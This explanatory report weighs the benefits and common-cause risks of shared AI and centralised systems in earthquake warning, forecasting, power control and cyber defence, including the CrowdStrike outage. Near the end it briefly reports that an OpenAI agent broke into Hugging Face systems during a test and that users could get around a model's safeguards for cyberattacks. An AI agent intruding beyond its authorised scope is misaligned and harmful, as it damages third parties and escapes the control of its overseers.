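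The clearest difference is in accountability. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert sent a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, which reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. Six days later members of Congress asked the director of USGS for an explanation, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). On 13 January USGS published a preliminary technical account, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), which attributes the alert to a combination of issues. This account came 40 days after the alert, while Google's explanation of the failure in Türkiye took about 29 months.

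This comparison is slightly skewed because false alarms are much easier to notice than missed alerts. Everyone who receives a false alarm soon finds out that nothing happened, but people who receive no alert may not know that they should have had one. Regular reports on each earthquake matter because they let outsiders look for missed alerts that nobody has complained about.

Public detection can also work with private delivery. In the three ShakeAlert states, Android phones show alerts generated by the public system, so Google delivers the message but does not decide whether there is an earthquake. The US government also has its own delivery channel, Wireless Emergency Alerts, which does not require a smartphone. *Latency and geofence testing of wireless emergency alerts (2023)* found that cheaper phones can receive these messages as quickly as more expensive ones.

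### AI forecasts of storms and floods

Forecasters can often predict a storm or river flood days ahead, and AI has already changed their work more than it has changed earthquake warning. Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move, while AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, began running its AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. ECMWF reported that AIFS outperformed the physics-based model on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, by up to 20%. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces many slightly different forecasts to show the range of likely outcomes.

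In June 2025, Google DeepMind reported a larger gain for an experimental cyclone model. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts were on average 140 kilometres closer to the storm's true position than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. A difference of that size can change which stretch of coast the authorities evacuate. But a cyclone's danger depends on more than the position of its centre. AI weather models have tended to underestimate the strongest winds because they smooth out the small core of the storm where those winds occur, and many cyclone deaths come from flooding.

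For rivers, the most useful measurement is Ryd and Nearing's comparison, which found that training on worldwide data improved the forecasts and further local training improved them again. Their score covers daily flow on all days, most of which had no flood. A flood agency would also need to know how many floods the model predicts, how many false alarms it gives and how many days ahead its warnings come, because the average score can improve without all three improving.

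### From better forecasts to fewer deaths

Forecasters can measure skill by comparing a forecast with what happened. To measure harm avoided, they also have to know what would have happened without the warning. A forecast reduces harm only if somebody sends a warning in time, people receive it, know what to do and do it, and the action helps. In the 2024 Valencia floods, the official phone alert came hours after forecasters had issued their highest warning.

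The Marmara survey gives some idea of how often alerts arrive too late or don't lead people to take cover. Of the 67,056 users who answered, about half said the alert came before the shaking. Of the reported responses, 21% were taking cover, 25% were warning others and 18% were doing nothing. The users chose whether to answer, so these figures may not be typical. Mousavi and colleagues found lower rates of protective action in other countries, such as Chile and the United States.

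The lives saved by an earthquake warning are hard to count, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an earthquake shakes a million people and would kill 100 of them without a warning. Half of them get an alert in time, and a fifth of those, or 100,000 people, take cover. If they face the same danger as everyone else, 10 of them would have died without the warning. If taking cover prevents half of those deaths, the system saves five people, and the toll is 95 instead of 100. Nobody could detect that difference from the death toll of one earthquake, because building quality and the time of day can change the toll by much more.

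Warnings can also do harm. At least 359 people in Istanbul were injured in the Marmara earthquake, mostly because of panic rather than building damage. The survey cannot show whether the alerts increased or reduced the panic. Taking cover under a table may do little to protect someone if the building collapses, but running outside during the shaking is also risky.

The evidence from Venezuela has the same gap. Simon writes that the alerts saved "perhaps several hundred people" but gives no method for the estimate. At least 2,295 people died, according to EMSC's *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026). In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, Mousavi points to surveys and to videos in which an alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking starts. The videos are good evidence that some people had time to act, but they are a poor basis for estimating how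 many lives the alerts saved, because people who died or got no alert are much less likely to have posted one.

Comparing Android and iPhone owners could give a better estimate, since Google's phone-based alerts in Venezuela went only to Android phones. Researchers would have to compare people in similar buildings at similar distances from the epicentre, because iPhone owners are probably richer and may live in safer homes. They would also need Google's records of which phones received an alert and when.

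## When does one shared system make the worst case worse?

In February 2023, about 10 million people in Türkiye did not receive Google's strongest earthquake alert because of one error by its software. Separate local systems might have made more errors in total, but each would have affected fewer people. A shared system can fail less often than the systems it replaces and still make the worst case worse. Whether fewer failures justify a worse worst case depends mostly on how often the separate systems would have failed together, and on how fast harm grows as more places fail at once.

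### How one fault disables several systems

An engineer who needs a reliable pump often installs two. If each is out of order 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are out only 0.01% of the time. But if a technician has fitted the wrong seal to both, they will probably fail together. This is called a common-cause failure.

The nuclear industry has studied these failures for decades because reactors depend on duplicate safety equipment. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 manual, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, describes a root cause, such as a wrong instruction, and a coupling mechanism, through which that cause affects several pieces of equipment. Two pumps may share a power supply, room, designer, manufacturer or maintenance crew. The manual treats chain reactions, in which one broken part breaks the next, as a separate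 problem.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. They point out that duplication protects against random failures but not against an error in the design. This matters especially for software because most software accidents, they write, come from a misunderstanding of what the program was supposed to do. A second copy of the program, or of an AI model, contains the same misunderstanding.

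### Twenty regions with one model or many

Suppose a country has 20 regions, and each runs its own AI model to keep its power on. Each model has a 2% chance of failing each year, independently of the others, and when it fails, its region loses power. The country could instead give all 20 regions one better model, trained on data from all of them. That model has only a 0.5% chance of failing each year, but if it fails, every region loses power.

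The separate models cause an average of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 regional failures a year, and the shared model causes 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. Sharing prevents three-quarters of the failures, so it is much better if 20 regional failures are exactly 20 times as bad as one.

Now suppose that harm grows with the square of K, the number of regions that fail in a year. One failure then counts as 1 and 20 failures count as 400. The expected value of K² is its variance plus the square of its mean, so for the separate models

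E[K²] = 20(0.02)(0.98) + 0.4² ≈ 0.55

and for the shared model

E[K²] = 0.005 × 20² = 2.0

Sharing now loses by a factor of almost four. With separate models, at least one region fails in about a third of all years, but three or more fail in only 0.7% of years. With the shared model nothing happens for 200 years on average, and then all 20 regions fail together. (The 0.55 is slightly too high, because it treats all failures in the same year as simultaneous. If they never overlapped, it would be 0.4.)

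The shared model would have the lower squared harm only if it failed less than about 0.14% of the time per year, or less than once every 700 years. An operator could hardly confirm such a low rate from experience.

### Why a large outage may cost more than its share

The answer depends on the assumption that harm grows with the square of K, the number of regions that fail. If harm grows with K raised to some other power, the two arrangements break even at a power of about 1.5. At that power, a failure of all 20 regions is about 90 times as bad as a failure of one, so the harm per region is about four and a half times what it would be if that region failed alone.

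There are good reasons to expect a shared system to make the worst case somewhat worse. When one region loses power, its neighbours can lend repair crews and generators, hospitals can transfer patients, and people can stay with relatives an hour away. When every region loses power, this help can only come from abroad. Backup supplies also run out. A hospital's diesel may last until the next region delivers more, but that region needs power to pump it. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on computer security, similarly argues that the damage from a wholesale failure depends on what is still working.

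A shared failure may also do less damage than a few local ones, for example if it lasts an hour and they last a week. If one software fault takes down 20 regions, one team can find it and send the same correction everywhere, while 20 unrelated faults need 20 diagnoses. So the exponent to use depends on the service and on how long people can manage without it. Squaring seems more reasonable for a long loss of electricity than for a short loss of a demand forecast.

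### The beta-factor model

The example also assumes that separate models fail independently, which is optimistic. Engineers often relax this assumption with the beta-factor model, the first that risk analysts applied to common-cause failures. It splits each region's total failure probability, Q, into two parts with a single number, β:

probability that a region fails alone = (1 − β)Q

probability that all regions fail together = βQ

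At β = 0 the regions are fully independent, and at β = 1 they always fail together. With Q at 2%, the results are:

| Arrangement | Average regional failures a year | Chance that one cause takes down all 20 in a year | Expected squared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, β = 0 | 0.4 | none | 0.55 |
| Separate models, β = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 1.3 |
| Separate models, β = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4% | 2.0 |
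| Separate models, β = 0.5 | 0.4 | 1% | 4.2 |
| One shared model | 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.0 |

At a β of about 0.2, the separate models do as badly as the shared one on squared harm, and they still fail four times as often on average. Above 0.25, even a total collapse is more likely with separate models, so a country that pays for 20 of them to protect itself from a common failure gets very little protection.

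The model exaggerates the danger for large groups because it assumes that a common cause always disables every member of the group. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it is reasonably accurate for up to three or four duplicate units and generally overstates the risk beyond that. If each common cause disabled only ten of the twenty regions, β would have to reach about 0.42 for the separate models to do as badly as the shared one.

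β is also hard to measure. Suppose pairs of pumps have failed singly 18 times and together twice. The manual's formulas give a β of 0.18 if the plants test both pumps at once and 0.10 if they test them in turn, and the records often don't show which they did. AI models in control rooms are too new to have even this kind of record. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted the approach to software in digital control systems, where analysts have to look at what the programs have in common.

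### Software monoculture

Geer and his co-authors argued in 2003 that the world's computers were far too alike. Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread rapidly because almost every computer they reached had the same weakness. Six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but many users had not installed it.

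Geer and colleagues distinguished between having more computers and having different ones, because extra computers help when one breaks at random but not when an attack can reach them all. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry, and claimed that this would remove the risk of monoculture.

In the 20-region example, a 50% cap would halve expected squared harm from 2.0 to 1.0 if two shared models serve ten regions each and each fails independently with probability 0.5%. That is still worse than the 0.55 for separate models. With four models serving five regions each, it falls to 0.51, and the average number of failures stays at 0.1. A few good models can therefore do better than either a single shared model or a separate model for each region, provided they are equally good and fail independently.

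In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, Belgaid (2026) derives a similar result for farms that follow AI advice. If the models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the effect of concentration depends on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 for one model, 0.5 for two with equal shares and 0.25 for four, and squared harm in the example falls in almost exactly the same way. But real models are not equally accurate. Using data on nine types of model in Moroccan cereal farming, Belgaid found that spreading farms evenly across them reduced the modelled total loss, but for every crop it also reduced farmers' accuracy by more than the limit set in advance. Diversity may require some users to accept a worse model for everyone's benefit, which they have little reason to do voluntarily.

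The 2003 report had a political side. Its publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in an antitrust case, and Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after co-writing the report. Microsoft was later adding some diversity of its own, announcing that Windows Vista would scramble its code to better resist worms, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). This made computers running the same product less alike to an attacker. Scrambling the code would not help against a faulty update from the supplier, like the one CrowdStrike sent out in 2024.

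### How alike are the errors of different AI models?

Twenty regions could buy from 20 different companies that all depend on the same supplier. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system, including training data, model weights, cloud providers and update channels. They warn that tampering with it can create a common risk for organisations that are otherwise independent. A common base model (a general model that companies adapt for particular uses) raises β in several ways. If its training data leaves out an event, every customer has the same gap. An attacker who finds an input that causes it to make an error can use that input everywhere, and a bad update can reach every product built on it.

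Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Across 349 models on one test, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another test, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

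On the larger test, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. So buying from different suppliers helps, but probably less than the number of suppliers suggests. Some of the overlap is also hard for a buyer to see. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

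A vote among models may not correct mistakes that they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

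AI forecasters also make correlated errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors from separate runs of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which made ten runs equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. By the averaging formula for correlated sensors, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that figure above 1.3.

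These correlations are relevant to β because β nearly equals the correlation between the failures of any two regions when failures are rare. In the example, that correlation is 0.197 when β = 0.2. Values of 0.68 and 0.77 are far above the level at which separate models lose their advantage.

The 0.7 figure should not be put straight into the beta-factor model, because the tests covered language models answering exam questions or forecasting events, not specialised models forecasting the load on a power line. Most of the errors were ordinary ones, and nobody knows whether rare, serious failures overlap as much. Some of the correlation also comes from the questions, since all forecasters are wrong about an event that surprises everyone, however differently they work. The results still suggest that a β of 0.2 is easy to reach, and that operators should have to show that their models are independent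 rather than assume it because the models come from different vendors.

### When sharing makes ordinary decisions worse

In the discussion so far, the shared model has been better on average and worse only when it fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a more accurate algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions even when nothing fails.

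In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own list, it would have had an independent judgment of who was best. That judgment is valuable because, under fairly general conditions, when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, either list's top candidate is better on average than its second.

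Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than the firms do but leaves both firms worse off than if neither used it. Each firm will still prefer to use the algorithm, whatever the other does. A nearly perfect algorithm avoids this problem because its second choice is the second-best candidate.

The result applies only when two users compete for the same things. It could apply to two utilities that use the same software to choose repair contractors after a storm, but not to two regions that each forecast their own demand, since a good forecast in one takes nothing from the other. Even in hiring, the damage may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall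 welfare there.

Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the problem (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). Some critics fear that one algorithm could shut a person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that several different algorithms contain more information than one of similar quality, but say that someone could combine them into a single algorithm that does at least as well. They are unsure whether this is practical. They also think discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

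That last advantage probably applies to infrastructure too, where one well-tested model may get more scrutiny than 20 obscure ones. The argument about jobs doesn't apply, because the number of regions that lose power in a year isn't fixed, and a shared fault can raise it from one to 20. A combined model may also make better forecasts, but if all 20 regions run it on the same software, they still share a point of failure.

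### Can control be central and local at once?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, his summary of the theory, describes four failures there that operators could easily have handled one at a time. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

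Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack to stop it. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Complex systems need local control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of several small, interacting failures. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, which Perrow considers "difficult, and perhaps impossible". He found that designers and managers of risky systems usually centralised control too much.

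A shared AI model could make this dilemma easier or harder. It lets central managers see more local detail than Perrow's managers could. But it also connects regions that were previously separate. And its training data is least likely to include the unusual combinations of small failures that Perrow worried about.

Researchers at Berkeley replied with examples of organisations that seemed to manage both. They studied US air traffic control, flight operations on Navy aircraft carriers and a Californian power grid, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations, and one feature was that authority could move in a crisis. For example, the chain of command runs an aircraft carrier, but even the lowest-ranked sailor can abort a landing.

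Dulac and colleagues object that these systems were not as tightly coupled as the researchers believed. Air traffic control keeps aircraft well apart and divides the sky into sectors, which leaves time to correct a mistake in any one sector. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. The sailor's authority also covers only one simple decision, in one direction. When local actions affect other places, people acting independently can cause an accident even if each decision looks sensible.

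This objection is strong for carriers and air traffic, but Dulac and colleagues say little about the power grid, which Perrow classes as tightly coupled. They also think Perrow is too pessimistic because he treats duplication as the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also simplify the system or loosen the connections between its parts.

The sailor's example shows that authority can safely move to the front line when the local action is simple and leads to a safe state whatever everyone else does. A waterworks operator who rejects a strange chemical dose and keeps yesterday's setting is in a similar position. Disconnecting an overloaded power line is different because the current moves to other lines and may overload them.

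Where local staff can step in safely, they can change the result for the 20 regions even if they often miss failures. Suppose the shared model still fails with probability 0.5% a year, but staff in each region have a 50% chance of noticing and switching to a simpler fallback in time. If each region's staff succeed or fail independently of the others, expected squared harm falls from 2.0 to about 0.53, slightly below the 0.55 for fully separate models, and the average number of regional failures falls to 0.05. The benefit shrinks if all the staff had the same training and see the same wrong reading, because they will then tend to miss the same failures.

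## What does shared cyber threat detection gain and risk?

Attackers often reuse methods that work, so a defender who has seen a method used against one water utility may be able to stop it everywhere else. Security companies and governments therefore pool threat detection across thousands of organisations. Pooling has stopped many attacks, but it has also caused one of the largest common-cause failures so far.

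### From one victim to a rule for everyone

In the usual commercial design, each customer installs sensors, small programs that watch its computers for suspicious activity. The sensors report to the security company, where analysts and machine-learning models look for signs of an intrusion. When they find a new intrusion method at one customer, the company sends a rule describing it to every customer's sensors, which can then block or report the same behaviour within minutes.

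CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways the company updates its sensors. The company builds its AI models into new versions of the sensor software. It sends rules for new attack methods from the cloud as separate files, so it can add a rule without changing the software.

A hypothetical attacker shows how much sharing can gain. Suppose the attacker tries the same method on 50 utilities, one a day, and each utility has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping it. If the utilities work alone, the attacker gets into 45 of them on average. If the first to notice can protect all the others at once, the attacker gets into a given utility only when that utility and every earlier one missed the attack. The expected number of victims is then

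0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 9

Small utilities probably gain most, because they are the least likely to notice an attack themselves. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, said that some rural utilities supplying military bases have one person working on IT, who is expected to keep out foreign governments (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

### What Britain's public programme has measured

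Security companies publish many figures on the attacks they stop, but they choose what to count and have a product to sell. Public programmes have less reason to exaggerate. One of the best known is Active Cyber Defence, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched in 2017.

One of its services, Protective DNS, handles the lookups that computers make to turn a website's name into a numerical address, and blocks those for names known to be malicious. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* explains that this keeps users away from harmful sites and stops malicious software already inside a network from contacting its controllers. The service relies on a central list of malicious names and does not need AI.

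In 2020 the service handled more than 237 billion lookups and blocked nearly 105 million of them, or 0.04%, according to Information Security Buzz. The blocked lookups were for nearly 160,000 different names, an average of about 650 per name. This is good evidence that a single entry on the central list gets used many times. But the number of blocked lookups doesn't measure how many attacks the service prevented, because one infected computer may try the same address thousands of times, and some of the blocked sites would have done no damage.

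SecurityWeek reported that the programme was aimed at commodity attacks, which are cheap and sent to many victims, rather than at skilled intruders who pick one victim. Shared rules should work best against commodity attacks because so many victims see the same thing. But a foreign intelligence service trying to break into a particular power company can build a method it has never used before.

### EINSTEIN, an earlier American attempt

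The US government also tried to protect its own networks against skilled intruders. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began a programme called EINSTEIN in 2003, with sensors where federal agencies connect to the internet. The first version recorded traffic. The second, in 2009, compared traffic with signatures, which are patterns found in known attacks, and alerted analysts to matches. The third, from 2013, could block malicious traffic.

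*Information Security* (2016), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found that EINSTEIN only partly met its goals. The system looked only for known patterns and could not flag unusual behaviour. Its signatures, of which about 2,300 were active, gave some coverage of only 29 of 489 known weaknesses in five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe Flash. Only 5 of the 23 agencies required to use the system were receiving its blocking service.

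DHS officials replied that agencies had their own tools for common weaknesses and that EINSTEIN was meant for attacks by foreign states. That division of labour is reasonable, but GAO found that EINSTEIN's signatures fully addressed only 8 of the 12 advanced threats it examined. The officials also acknowledged that many agencies' own systems probably had more signatures than EINSTEIN did, so it may have added little for those agencies.

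Every sensor had to run the same signatures because the software could not apply different rules to different agencies. A small agency might still need a signature long after a large one had its own protection against the threat, but DHS had to choose one setting for both. Agencies also disagreed with DHS about whether DHS had sent them certain warnings.

DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the programme by 2014 and expected the total to reach about $5.7 billion by 2018. Yet GAO concluded that the department was "unable to describe the value" of the system because none of its measures covered the quality or accuracy of detection.

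In July 2015 the Office of Personnel Management reported that intruders had compromised its background investigation files on 21.5 million people. Before the breach, the blocking version of EINSTEIN was available to only a fifth of the government, according to FCW's *GAO report highlights Einstein shortcomings* (2016). DHS then made it available to the whole government. The department stressed that this version could use classified information, which commercial products could not, but it also said that no single system would be enough.

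By 2019 GAO had marked all nine of its recommendations as implemented, but some were modest. One required DHS only to establish that detecting unusual behaviour was feasible. In 2020 EINSTEIN missed the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers hid inside an update to widely used network software and so matched no known signature.

CISA, which now runs federal civilian cyber defence, has since moved much of EINSTEIN's work to other services. In 2022 it introduced a Protective DNS service, and in 2023 it asked Congress for money to build a new system for pooling and analysing security data. A 2021 executive order also required agencies to put detection software on individual computers, the same general design as CrowdStrike's. Software installed there can detect activity that a sensor at the network's edge cannot.

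### Why faster attacks favour a central defence

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, says the fastest AI-assisted attacks now take 25 minutes from first entry to data theft, while an average company takes days to notice an intruder. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI than a year earlier. POWER magazine reported both figures in an article on what they mean for grid operators. Both companies sell protection against these attacks, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but the overall trend is plausible.

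The number of victims among the 50 utilities depends on how quickly the attacker and the centre act. If the attacker tries one utility a day, the hour the centre needs to write and send the rule hardly matters. If AI lets the attacker try one every five minutes, that hour exposes another 12 utilities, and the expected number of victims rises from 9 to about 20. At that pace the attacker will have tried all 50 within about four hours, so if the centre needs a day, the shared rule will protect none of them.

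Faster attacks therefore strengthen the case for a centre if it can act quickly and weaken it if it can't. AI may also help a centre act faster. Amazon's cloud division says its AI tools cut the time engineers spend analysing security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. A large utility could buy similar tools, but it would still lack evidence from the other 49.

The case for shared detection is even stronger for operational technology. An office computer may install a security fix overnight, but updating a power company's control equipment can take months or years, because the company often has to plan an outage and get its vendor's agreement first. A detection rule can give some protection in the meantime. However, many controllers are too old or simple to run a sensor, so the rules mostly protect the ordinary computers around them.

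Attackers can also use AI to change their methods from one victim to the next. A detection rule that matches a particular file will then fail sooner than one that matches behaviour, such as an office program trying to send commands to a pump. If the attacks have nothing recognisable in common, sharing rules helps little, however fast the centre works.

### Who gets the AI companies' help

In 2026 two AI companies began offering defenders models that search software for flaws, so that its owners can fix them before an attack. Finding one flaw in a product that many utilities use can protect all of them.

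In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with strong hacking skills. In June it announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, this time including power and water organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found, but not necessarily fixed, more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. A list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker.

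Anthropic decides which organisations join Project Glasswing, and each must meet its security requirements. The company expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, about a thousand times as many as it has let in. It has good reasons for caution, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But Business Standard's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 15 more countries, India gets access* reported that the company declined to publish the list of members or countries. A city that wants to know whether its water supplier is covered therefore has to ask the supplier.

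Access also depended on the US government. In mid-June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a warning that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, including those in the United States.

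Some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join but learned that it could no longer have access. The Commerce Department reopened Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations after two weeks. It lifted the controls at the start of July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

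A gap of less than three weeks is probably tolerable for a tool that searches for flaws, since repairs already made stay in place. The same gap would be much more dangerous for a utility that relied on the model to read its alerts every night.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is open to more organisations. About 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it on 3 September, when OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Water and electricity operators, local governments and small banks are among those with priority. Defenders can use OpenAI's ordinary models for routine work, while approved organisations can get specialised models for more sensitive tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), OpenAI is also training a first group of water and public-sector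 staff but has not disclosed the group's size.

The $1 billion is mostly credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company wants defenders to use it within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that there is no list price to measure the discount against, and that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". This last objection is strong, though the training partly answers it. It also applies to Glasswing, because a list of flaws helps only an organisation with people to fix them.

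The subsidy could also leave utilities dependent on OpenAI. When it ends after six months, a small utility that has built its security work around Daybreak will have to pay, find another supplier or go back to what it did before. Regulators often limit how much of their technology spending utilities can recover from customers (Mak, 2026, *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*). Utilities could reduce the risk of dependence by keeping their findings and test procedures in a form that another company's model can use.

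OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread while building some of the models that make them possible. In July, during a test, one of its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A water utility could still benefit from OpenAI's help, but these are reasons to have someone other than the supplier measure how well it works.

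### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and starts early when a computer boots, so it can catch attacks that begin before most other programs are running. But a serious error in the kernel stops the whole computer, while an error in a word processor usually closes only that program.

The failure began with how the sensor handled a new type of rule, which CrowdStrike introduced in February 2024. These rules were defined with 21 fields, or pieces of information to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

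The missing value did no harm for months, because every rule CrowdStrike had tested or sent out contained a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard means "accept anything", so the sensor never had to look at the value. All 12 standard automated test cases used the wildcard too. Several successful releases then made the new type of rule look safe, although none of them had required the sensor to read the missing value.

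The final steps took place on 19 July:

1. CrowdStrike prepared two new rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field.
2. An automatic checker approved them, because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
3. At 04:09 UTC the company released the file to its customers' Windows computers, with no trial on a small group first.
4. Each sensor that received it looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list of 20 and crashed Windows.
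5. At 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after the release, CrowdStrike withdrew the file.

Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Machines that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected. The withdrawal came too late for most of the others, because they crashed again each time they started, often before they could download the corrected file. Technicians had to start them in recovery mode and delete the bad file, often by hand, one machine at a time. If a company had encrypted its disks, technicians also needed a recovery key for each computer, and some of those keys were stored on computers that had crashed.

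Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Hospitals postponed operations, some US emergency call centres lost their systems, and banks and broadcasters had outages. The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that provide essential services. Such organisations are also the most likely to buy strong protection. A product's overall market share can therefore badly understate the damage its failure would do.

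The insurance analysts Parametrix used a model to estimate that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. The estimate leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and companies outside the United States. Delta Air Lines claimed losses of about $500 million, a claim CrowdStrike disputed. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

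The fault was in a set of rules, not in an AI model. CrowdStrike's sensors do contain AI, but the company describes the rules as a separate component. An AI model delivered in the same way could fail just as widely, and the failure might be harder to diagnose than this crash, which engineers could trace to a count that was off by one.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it. It also added tests that do not use wildcards and hired two outside firms to review the code. These changes address this error and similar ones, while two others limit the damage from unforeseen errors. New rules now go to a small group of computers first and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong, and customers can choose when and where to accept them. Before the failure, many customers had delayed installing new versions of the sensor software,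 but that did not protect them from a faulty rule file.

### What a slower release costs

On 19 July CrowdStrike's delivery system worked as designed, putting a new rule on millions of computers almost at once. The same speed would have protected those computers from a fast-moving attack. Releasing rules in stages limits the damage from a bad one, but leaves most customers exposed to the attack while the first group tests the rule.

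Sending out a new detection rule in stages gives an attack more time to spread, and the added harm depends on the length of the wait and the speed of the attack. Suppose a company protects 10 million computers and an attack is taking over 1,000 of them an hour. If the company sends the rule to 1% of the computers and waits ten minutes before sending it to the rest, the attack takes over about 165 more than if every computer had received the rule at once. If it waits an hour at 1% and then two hours at 10%, the attack takes over about 2,800 more. But staging also limits the damage from a faulty rule. A rule that crashes every computer it reaches would take down 100,000 machines instead of 10 million if the company notices during the first stage.

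Now suppose that a computer in an attacker's hands is 100 times as bad as one that has crashed. The ten-minute wait is then worthwhile if more than about one rule in 600 would crash every machine. The three-hour version needs a much worse rate, about one in 35. If the attack is taking over only ten computers an hour, the ten-minute wait pays off even if only one rule in 60,000 is that bad. (All these figures count harm per computer. If harm grows faster than the number of computers that fail, as it did for the 20 regions, waiting is worthwhile more often.)

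A short first stage therefore makes sense for most rules, with immediate release reserved for rules against attacks that are spreading very fast. A first stage would almost certainly have caught the CrowdStrike fault, which crashed computers soon after the file arrived. It would be less useful against a rule that wrongly blocks a program used only at the end of the month, because the rule would look fine in ten minutes of testing.

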